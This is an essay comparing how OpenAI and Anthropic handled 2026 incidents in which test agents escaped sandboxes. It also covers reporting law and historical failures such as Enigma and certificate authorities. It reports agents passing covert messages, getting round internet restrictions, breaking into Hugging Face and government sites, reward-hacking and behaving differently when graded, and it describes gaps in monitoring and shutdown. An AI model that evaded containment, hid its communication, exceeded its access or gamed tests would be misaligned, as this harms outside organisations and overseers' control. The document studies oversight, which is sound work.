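A developer can't recall stolen weights, but it can stop its own tests and training runs whenever it likes. If models have escaped from a sandbox or seen the answers to a test, it can suspend that sandbox or test. This delays its research, though, and the early signs of a failure often look harmless.

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each found that models under test had broken into other organisations' systems. Readers can compare the two responses by asking who noticed the failure, whether the company suspended what had failed, whether it searched earlier records for similar cases, and whether outsiders could check its conclusions. Searching earlier records matters because a sandbox may have been failing to contain models for months before anyone noticed.

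### What OpenAI saw before July

OpenAI tests many of its models as *agents*, which work through a task in many steps and use tools such as a web browser. In May it was training agents that it meant to keep offline and apart from one another. They found ways to leave each other messages, and by 26 May some had reached the internet, according to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August. An OpenAI team noticed the messages and the internet access in late May. In early July, the managers who handled security incidents still didn't know about the messages or understand why they mattered.

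On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Staff investigated and found that the agents were exchanging messages through an internal software service. On-call staff advised that "stopping the evaluation run was not required". The agents already had administrator access to the service, and on 4 July their heavy use crashed it.

After the crash, OpenAI discovered how much access the agents had. It took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, closed the routes it knew about and reported a flaw to the service's maker. It restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found another way onto the internet and were exchanging messages again.

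OpenAI closed the hole, which is a reasonable response to an ordinary break-in because it keeps the intruder out. But it then gave the same test to the same kind of agent without having worked out why its agents kept looking for holes. The model that later led the attack on Hugging Face was partly trained while the messages and the internet access were available. OpenAI thinks this training also rewarded some elaborate cheating, which may have made the model more likely to cheat again.

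The staff on call in June could not have foreseen the attack, but they didn't need to foresee it to justify stopping the test. Stopping a test sets research back a few days, so the reasoning that led OpenAI to replace its signing keys in April also favoured a stop. However, the delay would have affected OpenAI, while much of the harm fell on Hugging Face.

At about this time, OpenAI did pause employees' access to a different, long-running model after failures that its tests had missed, as it explained in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026. That model had escaped a sandbox and posted to GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*.

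OpenAI published two accounts of the July incident on 26 August, which differ slightly in how they assess the company's conduct. In the technical report, OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In a shorter summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it says they "should" have. This is closer to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which says the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

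### How OpenAI learned what its agents had done

The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and published a notice on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data.

On 19 July OpenAI's security tools raised an alert about agents inside its own network. At first nobody connected this with Hugging Face. On 20 July investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company, so OpenAI asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after its break-in, and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison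 calls this exchange his favourite detail.

OpenAI announced its role on 21 July and said that its security team had found the activity internally (OpenAI (2026)). The team did detect the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own network, through an alert on 19 July. But Hugging Face had noticed the break-in days earlier, and OpenAI needed Hugging Face's records to confirm the link.

OpenAI already had software that might have detected the problem sooner. It checks for signs of trouble in the reasoning that OpenAI's models write out as they work. OpenAI was using it on many training runs, but not on these tests. OpenAI says the version it was using by late August would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate favors the software, since OpenAI had spent the previous month studying the incident and improving its monitoring.

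### The shutdown, the search and the reviewers

Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that on 20 July OpenAI blocked ExploitGym altogether and shut down the service that ran its training sandboxes. By 23 July, OpenAI believed it had shut down everything that used the family of models mainly responsible and locked away their weights. On 29 July it found one more version still running, much as a company replacing its credentials can overlook one.

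OpenAI also searched its records of millions of earlier training and test runs, including the agents' written reasoning. It found that attempts to probe the surrounding systems and to communicate without permission had become more common during a training run that helped produce the model. OpenAI therefore had evidence of the problem in its files before July but hadn't looked for it.

The number of known incidents grew as the search went on. On 28 July OpenAI reported that its agents had used four accounts on four outside services in connection with the attack, and a few more in other tests. By October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Most of these cases may have been minor. OpenAI said in July that it knew of nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face break-in, and the longer list doesn't contradict that. But the July figure was far too low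 as an estimate of the total.

OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike to check its main findings. It also gave two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, access to study how the agents had behaved. Their report is 91 pages long, compared with 37 for OpenAI's. But OpenAI had asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). This excluded the signs in May, the decision of 27 June and the repairs of 5 July, which all concern how people at OpenAI behaved. Outsiders have only OpenAI's account of those events, though it does not flatter the company.

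Security experts quoted in IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) objected that the technical report did not answer wider questions, such as what standards and controls the whole industry should adopt.

### The summer pause in training

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. The pause covered reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release. In this kind of training, a model practises tasks, and training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. OpenAI had also stopped its most capable models from running code or using internet tools in its research systems, and then decided case by case what could resume. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold. OpenAI has acknowledged that other research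 continued.

OpenAI said it slowed down because of the Hugging Face attack and because of early evidence that a coming model called Astra might be dangerously good at hacking. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company told reporters its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". OpenAI's own rules required a pause if a model's hacking ability reached the level the company calls "Critical", so on this account it was partly following its policy. But Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on 28 July that the attack had forced the company to pause training. That was ten days before OpenAI determined that Astra might be at the Critical level. The attack therefore seems to have started the pause, and Astra gave OpenAI a reason to go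 further.

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that new safety requirements were in place by then, including stronger sandboxes and tighter limits on internet access. OpenAI also now monitored all training and testing in which its more capable models used tools. It estimated that this added about 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the monitored models. If the monitoring software reported a likely breach of a critical boundary, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

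OpenAI also had some evidence that Astra behaved better. In a simulated setting, OpenAI gave models the hardest ExploitGym tasks and checked whether they attacked the systems around the test instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the July incident, attacked those systems in 56 per cent of the tests, while Astra never did.

That is a large difference, but how much weight "never" carries depends on the number of tests. A model that attacks 3 per cent of the time has about a 1 in 20 chance of getting through 100 tests without an attack, and a company that then ran a thousand such agents could expect about 30 attacks. Models may also behave better when they recognise a test, and OpenAI had found that its agents in July often reasoned about how the company would grade them. The run that OpenAI restarted was also for future versions of Astra, which could turn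 out differently from the one it had tested.

### The September pause

On 20 September, about three weeks after the restart, an agent in a training run got around OpenAI's internet restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The agent was supposed to search a stored copy of the web for information about the author of a blog post.

This time OpenAI's monitoring detected the problem, and a reviewer acknowledged the alert. But the run didn't stop automatically as it should have, and staff were unsure whether to stop it. They stopped it manually about two and a half hours later, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. If the 30-minute rule from August applied to this alert, they took about five times the time allowed.

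OpenAI then paused all other training and testing of its most capable models, along with any use of them that involved tools. It explained that its *safety case* for this run, the argument that the run was safe to carry out, had relied on the model being unable to reach the live internet. Once that proved false, every other run that relied on the same assumption was in doubt. DigiNotar faced a similar problem with its certificates, but kept trusting those it hadn't yet found to be false.

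OpenAI would resume training only after confirming that it had closed the gap and testing its defences further. It also decided not to resume training the model involved. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company expects to "hit pause" again as new problems emerge.

OpenAI ended the pause on 1 October, 11 days after it began, but did not announce this until 23 October. The company had set teams of agents to try to break out of its research systems. They succeeded by using previously unknown flaws and mistakes in OpenAI's settings, which the company says it fixed. According to the statement quoted in ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the exercise found no way onto the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from the monitors.

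This claim is narrower than it first appears, because it could be true even if a hidden route exists that takes some effort to find, or an easy route that the monitors would notice. In the second case, safety depends on how fast somebody stops the run, which took two and a half hours in September. OpenAI says it has improved its shutdown system since then.

Outsiders have confirmed some of the weaknesses but not the repairs. On 22 October METR and Redwood reported that a trial review earlier in the year had found several flaws in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI's case for resuming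 training in October relied heavily on those internal systems.

### Telling the organisations affected

OpenAI told Hugging Face about its agents' role on the day it discovered it, but was slower to tell some others. On 25 September it disclosed that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. In one, agents took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet. In another, they found keys for requesting data from the Department of Education, but according to Condon they collected only public information. OpenAI warned the agencies involved.

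Transluce, which evaluates AI systems, reported that agents apparently belonging to OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack into a Department of Education website. OpenAI hasn't confirmed this. The department said it had found no evidence that its website was affected, which is consistent with a failed attempt.

OpenAI later admitted that it had also delayed telling the Australian government about access to a portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. A late notice can do harm even if the agents took nothing. A portal's owner has no particular reason to examine its logs until it hears about the access, and many organisations delete their logs after a few months. OpenAI's records show what its agents tried to do, but only the portal's owner can check what its systems gave them.

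Companies can have good reasons to withhold information. Altman said in September that OpenAI would be as open as it could, but that its agents had found weaknesses in other companies' systems and that those companies should decide whether to disclose them. Publishing a weakness before it is fixed would help criminals. That justifies keeping the details from the public for a while, but not a delay in telling the system's owner.

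eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* raises a different objection. It describes a later case in which OpenAI's agents exchanged thousands of messages through a website without breaking into it. No clear standard says whether a company has to report something like that, so companies largely decide for themselves what the public hears. OpenAI said it was working on a set of rules for disclosure.

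### How Anthropic responded

Anthropic stopped its external cyber evaluations on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. It found incidents going back to April and disclosed them on 30 July. Its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests that were set up wrongly, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). One model, Mythos 5, had published a malicious software package that then ran on 15 systems. Anthropic also paused some riskier training for several weeks, as it explained in August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. In September it disclosed a fourth incident, according to Reuters.

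| | OpenAI, July | OpenAI, September | Anthropic, July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who noticed? | Hugging Face caught the break-in; OpenAI staff had seen earlier signs | OpenAI's monitoring | Anthropic, up to three months late |
| Did the company suspend use? | Not on 27 June; briefly on 5 July; fully from 20 July | The run after about two and a half hours, then similar work until 1 October | From 23 July |
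| Did it search earlier records? | Yes, after 20 July | A wider search was already under way | It found cases back to April |
| Could outsiders check? | Partly: METR and Redwood studied one week | They had found other flaws but had not verified the fixes | The facts come mainly from Anthropic |

Once Anthropic stopped its tests, it told the public within a week, while OpenAI took more than three weeks to go from the alert of 27 June to its announcement. But Anthropic had OpenAI's example to learn from. By 23 July the industry knew that models could break out of a hacking test and attack a real company, which had been much harder to believe in June. And the April incidents had gone undiscovered for about three months, so Anthropic's monitoring of its tests can't have been much better than OpenAI's.

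Outside evaluators have had similar trouble. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that GPT-5.6 Sol had taken two unsanctioned actions on the internet during one of the institute's hacking tests. According to OpenAI, the institute hadn't explicitly told the agents how they could and couldn't use the internet, and considers this a possible cause.

### A test whose answers were public

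The measure that fails can also be the test itself. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems, each based on a fault that someone reported in an open-source project and a programmer fixed. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and it passes if its own fix satisfies a set of automatic checks.

OpenAI released this version of the test in August 2024, after paying programmers to remove unfair problems from an earlier one. For the next year and a half, AI companies routinely quoted their scores on it when they launched new models. On 23 February 2026, OpenAI published an audit and said the test had lost its value as a measure of coding ability.

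The audit, which The Decoder describes in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. It also found that at least 59.4 per cent of the 138 problems that models often failed had checks that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the whole test.

Memorising the original fix inflates a model's score, while the faulty checks can lower it by rejecting correct fixes that differ from the original. If the faulty checks rejected every correct solution except the original, a perfect programmer who had never seen the answers would score only about 84 per cent, and a model that remembered the answers could score higher. The size of each effect differs from model to model, so nobody can correct the old scores by subtracting the same number of points from each.

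The test's answers were exposed from the first day, without any theft, because the original fixes were on public websites before the test existed and AI companies train their models on enormous amounts of public code. Anyone who knew where the problems came from could have suspected this. OpenAI deserves some credit for auditing a test that it had helped to create and used to advertise its own models.

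Outsiders can verify this failure more easily than any of the sandbox escapes, because anyone can examine the public test problems for faulty checks. Finding out which models saw which answers is harder, because companies don't publish their training data. The research group Epoch AI still didn't rate the test "Flawed" until 3 September, more than six months after the audit.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer test from the company Scale AI, as a replacement. Scale AI keeps some of the test's problems private, so models are less likely to have trained on them. But the private problems can still leak, because testing a model requires sending them to it.

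Another remedy is to keep writing new questions. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can exploit known software flaws, but OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the material. It therefore built its own version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but with only 20 flaws, each one is worth five percentage points.

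## What must developers do, and whom must they tell?

OpenAI and Anthropic largely decided for themselves when to tell the public that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. Some laws now require developers to report such incidents, and a few also cover the theft of a model. But the AI laws set no deadline for replacing what was compromised, whereas a certificate authority may have only a day to revoke a certificate.

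An invented example helps to compare these rules. On Wednesday 3 February 2027, a developer's security staff discover that a very large file left the company's network over the weekend. They think it was probably the weights of the company's best model, but the logs are incomplete. Nobody has posted the weights online, and the staff know of no harm done with them. The company offers the model in Europe, California and New York, and its shares trade on a US stock exchange.

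### The European Union

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable or popular enough to cause large-scale harm. Article 55 (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires these developers to protect their models against attack and to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, part of the European Commission.

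The Act defines a serious incident by its results, which DLA Piper (2025) lists as death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The theft in the example has caused none of these yet, so the Act alone may not require a report.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) is stricter. Developers can sign this voluntary code to show that they comply with the Act, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have done so. It gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, which expressly includes the copying of model weights. This applies even if they only "suspect with reasonable likelihood" that their model was involved. If the developer in the example has signed, it should report to the AI Office by Monday 8 February.

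Reporting copied weights is the safer choice, although the developer's lawyers could object that the Code gives the Act's definitions priority over its own, and that the Act's definition of a serious incident requires harm. The European Commission's *Recital 115*, an explanatory passage of the Act, also mentions theft and accidental leaks under the duty to protect a model, not under the duty to report. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) doesn't settle the question, because it deals with a different article. But the lawyers' reading would make the Code's mention of copied weights almost pointless, since the five days would begin only after some other harm. Reporting also takes little effort, and Rhein-Zeitung's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026) gives the maximum fine for inadequate safety measures as €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover,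 whichever is higher.

The first report must cover what happened, when, who was harmed and what the developer is doing about it. The developer can note anything it doesn't know yet. The Commission published a form for these reports in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. The developer must then investigate the causes and effects and send an update at least every four weeks, so the first would be due by 8 March. A final report is due within 60 days after the incident is resolved. It is hard to say when a theft of weights is resolved, because the thief's copy keeps working.

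The Code sets no date by which the developer must replace anything. Its closest requirement is a general rule, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, that developers may keep developing, selling or using a model only while its risks are acceptable. Otherwise they must reduce the risks and, if necessary, restrict or withdraw the model. This rule could matter if the thief is using the copy to look for ways around the hosted version's safeguards. The Code also exempts a model from its security rules if anyone can already download a more capable one, which fits LLaMA's situation after Meta published its successor.

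The five-day deadline also covers cyberattacks by a model. OpenAI established on 20 July 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, so under the Code a report would have been due by 25 July. OpenAI told the public on 21 July. Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) reports that a Commission spokesman, asked about this incident and Anthropic's, said only that the Commission was in close contact with both companies.

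The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. Within about a month it had sent more than 30 AI companies requests for information about safety, security and copyright. It didn't name the companies at first, but Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said in October that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received binding requests. A request can lead to a formal investigation, but it doesn't mean the Commission has found a violation.

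These requests can go further than incident reports, because the Commission can ask a developer how it would notice a theft. For example, it can ask about two measures in the Code. Signatories are supposed to keep a register of every device and location that stores the weights, and to set up alerts for any copying of the weights to a device outside the company's control.

### California and New York

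California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it (Counsel Stack). But the theft of weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury (Mayer Brown, 2025), so the developer in the example doesn't have to report anything to the state yet.

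SB 53 sets a shorter deadline for emergencies. If a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. When weights are stolen, this rule can only prevent further injuries, because the theft doesn't count as a critical safety incident until somebody has been hurt.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 after negotiating amendments that the legislature passed later, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that developers must report incidents within 72 hours to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The 72 hours start when the developer determines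 that an incident has happened, or when it knows enough for a "reasonable belief" that one has. So a developer can't gain time by waiting to be more certain, as Microsoft did before it approached CISA.

The amended law also seems to require developers to report a theft only if it causes harm. Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* describes the duty as covering unauthorised access to weights that causes harm. The version the governor first signed was broader and included theft that gave "demonstrable evidence of increased risk of critical harm", according to the National Law Review. The theft of a leading model could well have met that test, and the developer in the example would then have had to report by Saturday 6 February, whereas it has no deadline yet under the amended version.

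Suppose the developer learns on 1 March that criminals used the stolen copy to plan an attack in which people were injured. It must tell New York by 4 March and California by 16 March. By 1 March, the thief has had the weights for about a month, and neither state's office has had reason to warn anyone.

A reporting law could exclude minor incidents by counting only a substantial copy of the weights, without requiring harm. With neither limit, an employee who opened the wrong folder might set off a report, and officials could receive so many trivial reports that they missed a serious one. But requiring harm would also delay reports of serious incidents until after an injury, and a warning would be most useful before then.

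Developers must sometimes report a safeguard failure even if it caused no harm. *California's SB 53*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, lists a model deliberately evading its developer's safeguards as a reportable incident. The law limits this to deception that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and excludes tests designed to provoke such behaviour. OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test when they attacked Hugging Face, but the test wasn't meant to make them attack another company, so a lawyer could argue either way about whether the exclusion applies.

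A bill in the US Congress would drop the harm requirement for stolen weights. The July text of *The Frontier Act* (2026), from the office of Representative Lori Trahan, would count any unauthorised copying of a frontier model's weights as a critical safety incident. It would also stop states from adding their own incident-reporting rules. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reported that in November Trahan proposed letting states keep laws that protect people better. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported on 2 December that there was still no comprehensive federal law.

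All these reports go to public authorities. None of the rules above requires a developer to notify an organisation whose systems its model broke into, so they wouldn't have made OpenAI warn Australia sooner about the Medicare portal.

### What investors have to be told

To protect investors, a rule that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2023 requires companies whose shares trade in the US to publicly disclose any material cybersecurity incident, which roughly means one that a reasonable investor would consider important. A company must decide whether an incident is material "without unreasonable delay". If it decides that the incident is material, it has four business days to disclose it. If the developer in the example decides this on Friday 5 February, it must file by Thursday 11 February. The US attorney general can allow a delay if disclosure would endanger national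 security or public safety.

This is the only rule here that would make the theft public. A start-up that earns nearly all its money from one model could hardly call its theft immaterial, but a company like Google's parent, Alphabet, which makes large profits from advertising, might. The rule doesn't apply to companies that don't have to file reports with the SEC.

Companies sometimes disclose an incident before they know whether it is material. In January 2024 Microsoft filed a notice under this rule about Russian hackers who had read its executives' email, but said the attack had not materially affected its operations. An SEC official later encouraged companies to report such incidents under a different heading, so that investors could tell which incidents companies considered material.

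### Why certificate authorities have to replace what is compromised

Certificate authorities and browser makers belong to an association called the CA/Browser Forum, which sets the rules for website certificates. If an authority gets evidence that someone has compromised a website's private key, it must revoke the certificate within 24 hours. A key counts as compromised if an unauthorised person has had access to it, even if nobody has misused it. For many other faults, such as wrong details in a certificate, the authority has up to five days. An authority that receives a report of a problem must also investigate and send its preliminary findings within a day.

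If the authority misses a deadline, browser makers expect it to explain why on a public website run by Mozilla, where anyone can ask it questions. Its answers affect whether browsers continue to trust it. In March 2024 the authority Entrust discovered that it had issued about 26,000 certificates with a formal error. Nobody had stolen a key, but Entrust was slow to revoke the certificates, and its explanations didn't satisfy the people questioning it. In June Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new Entrust certificates that autumn, citing this and earlier failures. Mozilla followed, and Entrust later sold that part of its business to a competitor.

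Browser makers can enforce the rules because a website can't use a certificate that its visitors' browsers reject. They don't need a court's permission, and websites can buy certificates elsewhere. They can also reject only an issuer's new certificates, as Google did with Entrust, so existing websites keep working while their owners switch issuers. This is easier than rejecting all of an issuer's certificates, which browsers had to do with DigiNotar because false ones had already been issued.

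Companies can still miss these deadlines when their customers aren't ready. In July 2024 DigiCert found that it had checked the ownership of some websites incorrectly. The rules required it to revoke the affected certificates within 24 hours, so it gave customers a day to replace more than 83,000 of them. Alegeus, a healthcare payments company, couldn't replace its certificates that fast and got a court order that temporarily stopped DigiCert from revoking them. DigiCert then gave customers with critical systems a few more days.

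| Rule | What triggers it | How sure the organisation must be | Deadline | What it must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | A serious breach, including copied weights | Reasonable suspicion | 5 days | Report and investigate |
| EU AI Act, without the Code | A serious incident, defined by harm | Not specified | "Without undue delay" | Report |
| California's SB 53 | Stolen weights that lead to death or injury, and some other incidents | It has discovered the incident | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | Report |
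| New York's RAISE Act | Stolen weights that lead to harm, and some other incidents | Reasonable belief | 72 hours | Report |
| SEC rule | An incident that matters to investors | It has decided that the incident is material | 4 business days | Tell the public |
| Certificate rules | A compromised website key | It has evidence | 24 hours | Investigate and revoke |

AI has no close equivalent of the browser. The European Commission can demand that a developer restrict or withdraw a model, and the developer would then lose access to a large market. That power could push developers to improve their security or to suspend a hosted model whose safeguards have failed, but it can't affect a stolen copy.

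### What the companies promise

The companies' own safety frameworks also mostly cover what happens before a theft. They describe how dangerous a model must be to need better protection, and what that protection should include. The companies revise these documents often, so the details depend on the version.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 calls for continuous monitoring of security logs and for staff on call around the clock to respond to incidents. It sets no deadline for telling anyone outside the company about stolen weights. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 comes a little closer to requiring disclosure. It says the company "aims" to share information with the authorities if a model reaches a dangerous level of ability and poses a serious risk to the public that the company hasn't reduced. A theft might create such a risk, but the framework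 sets no deadline, so the company can decide when to report it.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of May 2025 was more specific about failed safeguards. The company had to find and fix ways around a model's restrictions quickly enough to prevent a meaningful increase in danger. If it couldn't protect a model well enough, it would withdraw the model or delete its weights. Anthropic rewrote this policy in February 2026.

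SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for identifying and responding to critical safety incidents. Anthropic published one in December 2025 and said it explained how the company protects model weights and responds to incidents. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework. The threat of a fine makes the promises more reliable, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less, because a commitment to take "appropriate steps" is much harder to break than a commitment to tell the police within two days.

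Outsiders find it hard to check whether a company is keeping such promises. In May 2025 Anthropic began applying ASL-3, a security standard meant to protect its most capable models against most thieves. An outside critic argued that Anthropic probably wasn't meeting it. Anthropic runs its models partly in other companies' data centres, and the critic thought hundreds of people there might have a motive and an opportunity to get at the weights. Anthropic seemed to exclude many of them from the standard as "sophisticated insiders", which the critic said readers of the policy wouldn't expect.

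Someone at Anthropic replied that the standard did cover partners' employees who could physically reach the machines but weren't authorised to access the weights. This person said that, as far as they knew, the company was well protected against those employees. They added that Anthropic would still treat a theft by someone outside the standard's scope as a security incident. But they said the decision wasn't theirs and they didn't know all the details of how Anthropic had checked its partners' security.

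The critic accepted the point about incidents and conceded that the number of people might be in the tens, depending on whom Anthropic had authorised. The two still disagreed about whether Anthropic was meeting its standard. The critic's numbers were guesses and the reply was a personal impression, so the exchange is weak evidence either way. It did show that "authorised access" is unclear, because permission to use the weights doesn't necessarily include permission to copy them to another machine. A developer has to distinguish the two before a theft, or it may not recognise one by somebody who was allowed to use the weights.

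## Why do organisations go on trusting what has been compromised?

A certificate authority's 24-hour deadline for revoking a certificate starts only when it has evidence that the key is compromised. The German naval staff never concluded that Enigma was compromised, because it found another explanation for each piece of evidence. Many owners of leaked API keys knew the keys were public but kept using them.

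There are six main explanations for this behaviour. Each predicts a slightly different pattern, so the cases can be evidence for or against it.

### Confidence in the design

Owners who believe that nobody could break their system are likely to blame any sign of trouble on something else, such as a spy, and to change their minds when somebody shows them a working attack. The German navy's handling of Enigma fits both predictions. The naval staff blamed traitors, captured papers and direction-finding for three years, then ordered changes to the wheels after Lieutenant Frowein showed in 1944 how to break the machine.

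German experts didn't trust every machine this much. Weierud and Zabell describe how Erich Hüttenhain, an astronomer, joined the armed forces' cipher department in 1937 and found that year, with a colleague, that they could solve a message from an early version of the teleprinter machine later called Tunny within two days. In 1939 he showed that he could solve another teleprinter machine, which the army considered secure, from a hundred letters. Experts could therefore lose faith in a machine quickly once a capable person attacked it. The navy kept its faith in Enigma partly because nobody there seriously tried to break it until 1944.

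OpenAI's pause in September 2026 also fits. The company had argued that a training run was safe on the assumption that the model could not reach the internet, and it abandoned that argument when an agent found a way to do so.

But this explanation doesn't apply to API keys on public web pages. Anyone can use one without breaking anything, so its owner can't be relying on the strength of the design.

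### Investigators who judge their own system

Psychologists call it *motivated reasoning* when a person's wishes steer their thinking towards a particular conclusion. Ziva Kunda reviewed the research in 1990 and concluded that people reach the conclusion they want only if they can find reasons that seem fair to them. If she is right, people who investigate their own system should do worst when the evidence is ambiguous.

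Peter Ditto and David Lopez showed in 1992 that people can be more sceptical of unwelcome evidence than of welcome evidence. They had students test themselves for an invented enzyme deficiency with a strip of paper that never changed colour. Students who believed that an unchanged strip meant bad news waited longer before accepting the result and were more likely to repeat the test. Similarly, the German naval staff questioned every sign that the British were reading Enigma but readily believed that the crew of a captured submarine had destroyed their cipher papers.

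A related idea is *escalating commitment*, people's tendency to put more into a failing choice because they made it themselves. In 1976 Barry Staw asked business students to play an executive who gives research money to one of a company's two divisions. Students who then learned that the division they had chosen was doing badly gave it an average of about $13 million of the next $20 million, while those who learned that a predecessor's choice was doing badly gave that division about $9 million.

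On this theory, the people who chose a system should defend it longest. The cases test this only weakly, because the records seldom show who chose which system. Dönitz, who used Enigma but wasn't responsible for its security, kept asking whether it was safe, while the staff who were responsible kept reassuring him. When the army examined the navy's procedures in 1944, it called them totally inadequate.

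In many of the later cases, an outsider also found what the owner had missed. Bias may be one reason, but the outsiders often had better information too. The State Department had a log that showed the intrusion into its email, and the Gmail user in Iran had a browser that rejected the forged certificate. An unbiased investigator who saw only DigiNotar's altered logs might also have missed that certificate. Insiders can be hard on their own work, as OpenAI was when it audited a programming test it had helped create.

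### Knowledge split between departments

In this explanation, somebody in the organisation already has the missing fact, and the decision changes soon after the right person learns it. The case of the US Navy's Atlantic Section fits almost perfectly, because the navies replaced the convoy cipher within weeks once the section could compare German orders with the Allied dispatches. Fenner never saw the captured Polish papers that could have changed the German assessment of Enigma. At OpenAI, one team knew about the agents' messages for more than a month before the managers who handled security incidents did.

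The sociologist Diane Vaughan found the same problem when she studied NASA's loss of the space shuttles Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. In *System Effects*, she calls it *structural secrecy*. The senior people who reviewed each launch relied on the project engineers for information, so a review designed to challenge the engineers' conclusions ended up approving them. This happened even though nobody at NASA hid the faults that later destroyed the shuttles.

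Modern companies have a similar division between managers and the staff of a *security operations centre*, the team that watches for attacks. Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues (2019) interviewed people in such centres for *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* and found that managers and analysts disagreed about the centres' problems.

Sharing information doesn't always solve the problem. Everyone involved at NASA knew about the faults. The staff on call at OpenAI on 27 June knew that the agents were exchanging messages, but didn't think this was serious enough to stop the test.

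### The cost of replacement

If organisations go on trusting compromised secrets because replacements are hard to provide, we would expect them to replace the easy ones promptly and delay over the others. RSA was slow to offer new tokens, which it had to manufacture and ship. The Admiralty had no new code book ready. Microsoft stopped rotating its consumer keys after an outage, although nobody seems to have thought old keys were better. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber Safety Review Board Report Slams Microsoft Security Failures* says that the manual rotation had also been infrequent, so the staff can't have had much practice.

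Security teams worry about disruption too. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 people who work in security operations centres and interviewed 21. They report that most centres avoid letting software respond to alarms automatically, because a mistaken action could interrupt the business. Before thieves attacked the American retailer Target in 2013, it had turned off the feature of its new $1.6 million detection system that deleted malware automatically. The system detected the thieves' malware, and a team in Bangalore passed the alarm to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it.

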